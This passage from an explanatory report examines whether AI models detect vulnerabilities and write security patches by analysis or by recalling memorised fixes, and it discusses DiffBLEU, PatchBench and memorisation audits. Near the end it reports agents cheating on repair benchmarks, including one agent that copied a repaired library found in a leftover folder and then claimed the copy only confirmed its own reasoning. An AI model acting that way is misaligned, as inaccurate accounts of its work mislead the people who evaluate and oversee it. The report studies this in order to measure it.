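The pairs show whether a verdict depends on the code, but testing whether a model remembers a particular advisory takes other runs. In one of these, the tester gives the model the same function with its own advisory, with no advisory and with the advisory for a different CVE. If the model reports the flaw from the wrong advisory, it is following the text instead of the code. Pairing MIT's 2007 advisory with the patched FreeBSD function would be an especially hard test, because nearly everything in the advisory except the missing check still fits that function.

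Another approach is to use CVEs published after the training cut-off as control items, with vulnerable and patched versions of each. The age of the code needs checking as well as the date of the CVE, because a new CVE can describe a flaw in old code. The FreeBSD function affected by CVE-2026-4747 had been public for about 17 years when the CVE appeared, so a model's training data could have included the function many times without including a report of the flaw.

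The evidence so far suggests that contamination gives models little help with this task. CWE-Trace, another 2026 study of vulnerable and patched code, found no measurable advantage from it, and Djiré and colleagues found a low memorisation advantage on CVEFixes, one of TrapEval's sources. However, a model that can barely tell vulnerable code from patched code has little accuracy for memory to explain. A stronger model could benefit more from remembering an advisory.

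### Why Mythos Preview's reports were mostly real

Of the 1,900 candidate vulnerabilities from Mythos Preview that people had reviewed, 1,726 (91%) proved real. The paired tests, whose results look very different, used much weaker models. They also measured how often a model flags safe code, whereas the 91% is the share of reported flaws that were real.

The process behind the reports also removes many false alarms before anyone counts them. Carlini and colleagues let Mythos Preview run the program to confirm or reject suspected vulnerabilities. The tool AddressSanitizer can detect memory errors like the one in FreeBSD when they happen. Another copy of the model then checks whether each report is real and important. The models in Fort's test had one attempt and no tools, so nothing corrected their mistaken argument about negative numbers.

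Running the program also helps catch outdated memories, because a model that remembers a flaw removed by a later patch will fail to trigger it. For someone who maintains the software, a reproducible error in the current version is better evidence than any ablation, because it confirms that the flaw is there. It doesn't show whether the model found the flaw by analysing the code or by remembering a similar one, which matters more for predicting how the model will do on software that doesn't resemble any well-known program.

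## Testing whether a security patch was worked out or recalled

A model's patch may run to dozens of lines, which gives a tester much more to examine than a verdict of "vulnerable" or "safe". The tester can compare the patch with the fix that the project's developers wrote. A close match may mean that the model memorised that fix. But a simple flaw may have only one natural fix, so anyone who understands the flaw would write much the same thing. For example, a good C programmer who had never seen Johnston's patch for FreeBSD would probably also add a check that rejects lengths above 96.

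Other flaws can be fixed in more than one place. *MemRepair* (2026) describes a flaw in njs, a JavaScript engine, that the developers fixed in the file that handles promises. An AI agent blocked the same attack by adding a check to the interpreter instead. If a model reproduced the developers' fix for a flaw like this one, memory would be a more likely explanation, because the model could have put the fix elsewhere.

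### How DiffBLEU compares two patches

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PATCHBENCH*, measured how often AI patches resemble historical ones. They used SEC-bench, a set of 300 known flaws in C and C++ programs, each with an input that makes the program crash. Their similarity score, DiffBLEU, has four parts:

DiffBLEU = 0.3 × wording + 0.3 × weighted wording + 0.2 × structure + 0.2 × data flow

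The wording score is based on how many short token sequences in the model's patch also appear in the developers' patch. The weighted version counts programming keywords such as `if` more heavily. The structure score compares branches and loops, and the data-flow score compares how variables get their values. Both also cover the code around the change. DiffBLEU ignores comments, replaces numbers and quoted text with placeholders, and keeps added lines separate from deleted ones. A patch that scores 0.8 on both wording measures and 0.7 on the other two gets 0.76 overall.

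Shen and colleagues count any patch above 0.75 as memorised. The table shows the share of patches above that threshold.

| Model | Model alone | Same model as an agent | Agent software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 8.3% | 22.0% | Codex |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.7% | 27.7% | Claude Code |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 13.0% | 24.3% | OpenHands |

The model alone received the code that the developers had changed and wrote a patch without running anything. The agent could read the whole project, compile it and try the crashing input again. The average share of near-copies was 11% for the model alone and 25% for the agent. Shen and colleagues suggest that the extra context helps the model recall more.

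Shen and colleagues set the threshold using human judgements of similarity. Kimi K2.6 patched 100 flaws from ARVO, a collection of reproducible vulnerabilities, and three security researchers labelled which patches were substantially similar to the developers'. When the threshold was checked on another 100 flaws, it produced no false positives, and 1.1% of the patches below it were similar to the developers'. That is one patch among about 90, so only about ten can have scored above the threshold.

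Nobody knew which fixes Kimi K2.6 had memorised, so this test shows only that DiffBLEU agrees with people about which patches look alike. In one near-copy, a patch for the image library OpenEXR, Codex added the same bounds check as the developers in the same place, but with a different error message and an extra change to a loop. Such a check is a standard repair, and the extra change cannot have come from the developers' patch.

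### Could better analysis explain the near-copies?

A patch that doesn't work is unlikely to resemble one that does. Near-copies should therefore become more common as a model's patches improve, even if memory plays no part. Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol stopped the crash in 97.3% of the SEC-bench tasks, but Shen and colleagues give no success rate for the models alone. Suppose that a model alone succeeds on 40% of the tasks and an agent on 97%, and that a quarter of the successful patches resemble the developers' in both cases:

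model alone: 0.40 × 0.25 = 10%

agent: 0.97 × 0.25 ≈ 24%

These shares are very close to the averages in the study, although recall is the same in both cases. Reporting near-copies as a share of working patches would make the comparison fairer.

The agents' results are more surprising because the agents had to find where to patch, while the models alone already knew. However, the crash report would often have helped the agents. It lists the functions that were running when the program crashed (the crash stack), and in 208 of the 300 tasks the developers had changed one of those functions.

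The other 92 tasks provide some evidence against recall. A model that recalled the developers' fix would look outside the crash stack, but 64% of the patches by Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol still changed a function on the stack. In many of these tasks, the agent was apparently following the crash report instead of recalling the fix.

*P2Patch* (2026), which presents a repair system that attacks its own patches, notes that memorisation is a weaker explanation for a difference in results between two set-ups that use the same model. The agent and the model alone have the same weights, so the difference is more likely to come from better analysis. But this is not conclusive, because extra code can also trigger recall, as it seemed to in the experiment by Liang and colleagues.

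Measuring DiffBLEU on flaws that developers fixed after the training cut-off would help show whether the agents worked out their patches or recalled them. If about 25% of the patches still resembled the developers', agents and developers independently reaching the same fix would explain the resemblance. If the share fell to, say, 8% on flaws of similar difficulty, recall would probably explain most of the original 25%. Shen and colleagues do not report results by training cut-off, and they acknowledge that they cannot trace patches to training data. Their 25% is therefore best read as the share of patches that look like the developers', an unknown part of which comes from memory.

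Another approach would be to compare two versions of one model, as Meeus and colleagues did with Olmo-3-32B. If only the later version had trained on the historical fixes, and many more of its working patches were near-copies of those fixes, that training would be the likely reason.

### Moving old flaws into new code

Shen and colleagues then built PatchBench, a benchmark designed to make memorised patches less useful. It contains 213 tasks from 32 projects, which they made in four steps:

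1. They chose historical flaws whose fixes lay outside the crash stack, so that an agent could not find the right place just by reading the crash report.
2. They reversed the developers' patch to get a change that reintroduces the flaw, then searched the project's history for the newest version in which that change still worked. The program had to compile and crash in the same way, and the old patch had to stop the crash.
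3. They mutated the code around the flaw until the old patch no longer applied. They renamed variables, rewrote loops, reordered code and sometimes moved a condition into a new function.
4. They wrote a new reference patch by hand for the mutated code, leaving out any changes unrelated to the flaw.

The third step uses the same kinds of rewrite as *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. The flaw stays the same but the text of a correct patch changes, so a model can't reuse the historical fix verbatim. It can still benefit from recalling the idea behind that fix, such as which value to check.

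On PatchBench, the share of near-copies fell to 0.0% for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, 1.4% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.9% for OpenHands with Gemini 3.5 Flash. This drop is evidence that the earlier near-copies came from memory, but it is weaker than it looks because the fixes in the new tasks were also harder to locate. About 40% of the patches scored zero because they changed entirely different places from the reference patch, so they couldn't have been near-copies even if the agent remembered the fix.

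A fairer test would compare results on the same flaws before and after the mutations. The 92 SEC-bench tasks with fixes outside the crash stack would also be a better baseline than all 300, but Shen and colleagues do not report the near-copy rate for those tasks separately.

The researchers' description of the zero scores suggests that they compared the agents' patches with the new reference patches. To find out whether a model is still reproducing the old fix, a tester also needs to compare its patch with that fix. Otherwise, the tester could mistake an old fix that no longer fits the code for an ordinary failure.

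### Patches that only stop one crash

PatchBench's other main finding is that a common way of checking patches overstates how many work. Many benchmarks rerun the original crashing input and accept the patch if the program no longer crashes. Averaged over 11 agents, 83.1% of patches passed this check, but only 45.3% also passed Shen and colleagues' stricter tests. The simple check inflated the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 (83.1 / 45.3).

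The stricter tests use fuzzing, which automatically generates many variations of an input. A patch must stop every variation that triggers the flaw, give the same output as the reference patch on harmless inputs, and pass the project's own tests. OpenHands with GPT-5 passed the simple check on 96.2% of tasks but solved 42.3%. The figures for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol were 97.2% and 59.2%.

In a typical failure, the agent adds a check where the program crashes and leaves the cause in place. For example, one SEC-bench flaw is in mruby, a version of the Ruby programming language. Its compiler sometimes fails to pack a function's arguments into a list, and the program crashes later when it tries to read that list. The developers corrected the compiler, whereas an agent added a check at the point of the crash. The check stopped the reported crash but left similar calls vulnerable.

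Memorisation cannot explain this inflation, because it occurred on tasks where near-copies had almost disappeared. Stricter tests do not rule out memorised patches, because a good historical fix deals with the cause of the flaw and should pass even if the model recited it. Testers therefore need separate checks for whether a patch is correct and whether the model worked it out from the code.

### Treating a match as a hypothesis test

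Some program-repair researchers use a hypothesis test to detect memorisation. Their null hypothesis is that the model has not memorised a fix, and they reject it if they observe an event that would be very unlikely if it were true. One such event is the model producing a patch that exactly matches the developers' fix. In tests on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs, 78.83% of GPT-3.5's correct patches were exact matches.

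An exact match is evidence of memorisation only if it would be unlikely otherwise. *XAgent* (2026), which presents an agent for repairing software, reports exact matches on 8.3% of its tasks. Most were edits of one or two lines, which leave few other ways to write the fix. *XAgent* concludes from the low match rate that the agent does not rely on memorised patches, but exact matching would miss functional memorisation.

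Exact matches are also fairly rare. SWE-bench (2025) checked the submissions to its own leaderboards and found an average exact-match rate of 6.7% on SWE-bench Verified, with a range from 0% to 13% after excluding one outlier. These figures include matches from both recall and convergence, so they are upper limits on the rate from convergence alone in those submissions. The outlier's rate was 78.7%, but its file contained 2,236 patches for a benchmark of 500 tasks. The rate was 3.2% on the correct 500, and the most plausible explanation for the rest is that someone accidentally included the reference solutions.

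DiffBLEU needs a similar baseline because it accepts looser matches. As an agent, GPT-5.6 Sol produced near-copies in 22.0% of tasks, or 66 out of 300. If competent programmers who had never seen the fixes produced near-copies 20% of the time, we would expect 60, and would see 66 or more by chance about one time in five. If their rate were only 10%, we would see 66 or more by chance less than once in a million times. Nobody has measured this baseline for SEC-bench.

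The hypothesis-testing study also ran a stronger test. It modified the buggy code so heavily that the original fix should no longer appear, then checked whether the model still produced it. GPT-3.5 did so for 81.82% of bugs and CodeLlama-7b for 88.24%. The edit is answer-changing, and these figures resemble a persistence rate. They also fit Djiré and colleagues' suggestion that models may recognise heavily leaked code despite small changes.

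A tester could make a similar edit to the FreeBSD function by adding eight bytes of header fields. The header would then take up 40 of the buffer's 128 bytes, and the largest safe length would be 88 instead of 96. A patch with the historical limit of 96 would still allow an eight-byte overflow, which a test program could trigger. Someone who calculated the limit from the edited code would have no reason to choose 96. DiffBLEU could miss this difference because it replaces numbers with placeholders.

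In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) apply a hypothesis test to the project instead of the patch. They first look for pieces of code that recur within the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from context. They then give the model the beginning of each piece and count how often it completes the rest correctly. If the model would complete 10% of the pieces from an unfamiliar project, it would have about a 1.1% chance of completing at least 6 out of 20. When the test suggests that the model trained on the project, they check whether the project's code contained the fix just before the training cut-off.

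On models with known training data, the method had an AUC of about 0.9. Removing the tasks it flagged lowered leading agents' success rates on medium-difficulty repair tasks by more than 20% of their original values, though part of the drop may have occurred because the remaining tasks were harder. The method could be used to compare a model's results on SEC-bench flaws whose fixes it had probably seen with its results on the rest. Shen and colleagues' study lacks this comparison.

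### Details that are absent from the workspace

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, uses a narrower rule that counts as evidence of recall only details an agent could not have got from the files and instructions it was given. *Recall, not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026) lists such details as long comments copied word for word, unusual phrasing, typos, and CVE numbers that appear in the historical fix but not in the task. DiffBLEU ignores comments, so it discards some of the best evidence.

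In one task from the web-publishing system Plone, a model reproduced the original fix's comments about which file types browsers may display and which they must download. Two programmers might well write the same security check, but they are very unlikely to explain it in the same words, so the matching comments suggest recall. Across the agents Endor Labs audited, 137 of 182 confirmed cases of cheating involved recall.

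A tester has to search the whole workspace before counting such a detail as evidence of recall. In another task, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 exactly reproduced a fix for the Python library Mako, including a comment mentioning issue 366. The agent had found a repaired copy of the library in a folder left over from testing. It wrote that the copy confirmed its own reasoning, but Compagna found no earlier draft or hypothesis in the record.

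Endor Labs's rule should produce few false alarms, but it will miss cases where a model recalls a fix and writes its own comments. Its counts are therefore closer to a minimum than an estimate of all recall. The counts also vary with the agent software. In *Claude Fable 5, take two* (Compagna, 2026), the model had 38 confirmed cases of cheating on 200 tasks with Claude Code and 29 with Cursor, 28 of them recall. After Endor Labs excluded these cases, the model produced more working patches with Cursor than with Claude Code. More successful agent software does not necessarily bring out more recall, although each combination of model and software attempted each task only once and the difference of nine cases could be chance.

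Anthropic combined these approaches to check Claude Mythos Preview's results on SWE-bench. A Claude-based auditor compared each patch with the reference fix and estimated the probability of memorisation. Anthropic told it to discount any overlap that a competent programmer would produce anyway, then recalculated the scores at every possible threshold for that probability. At a threshold of 0.7, which removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each benchmark, Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points.

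A patch can show clear signs of recall even when the model did not need to recall anything. On one task, Mythos Preview worked out, built and tested its own solution, then seemed to remember the reference fix. Its final patch contained the same helper functions as that fix. A tester who saw only the final patch would have good reason to call it recalled, and would miss the model's earlier solution.
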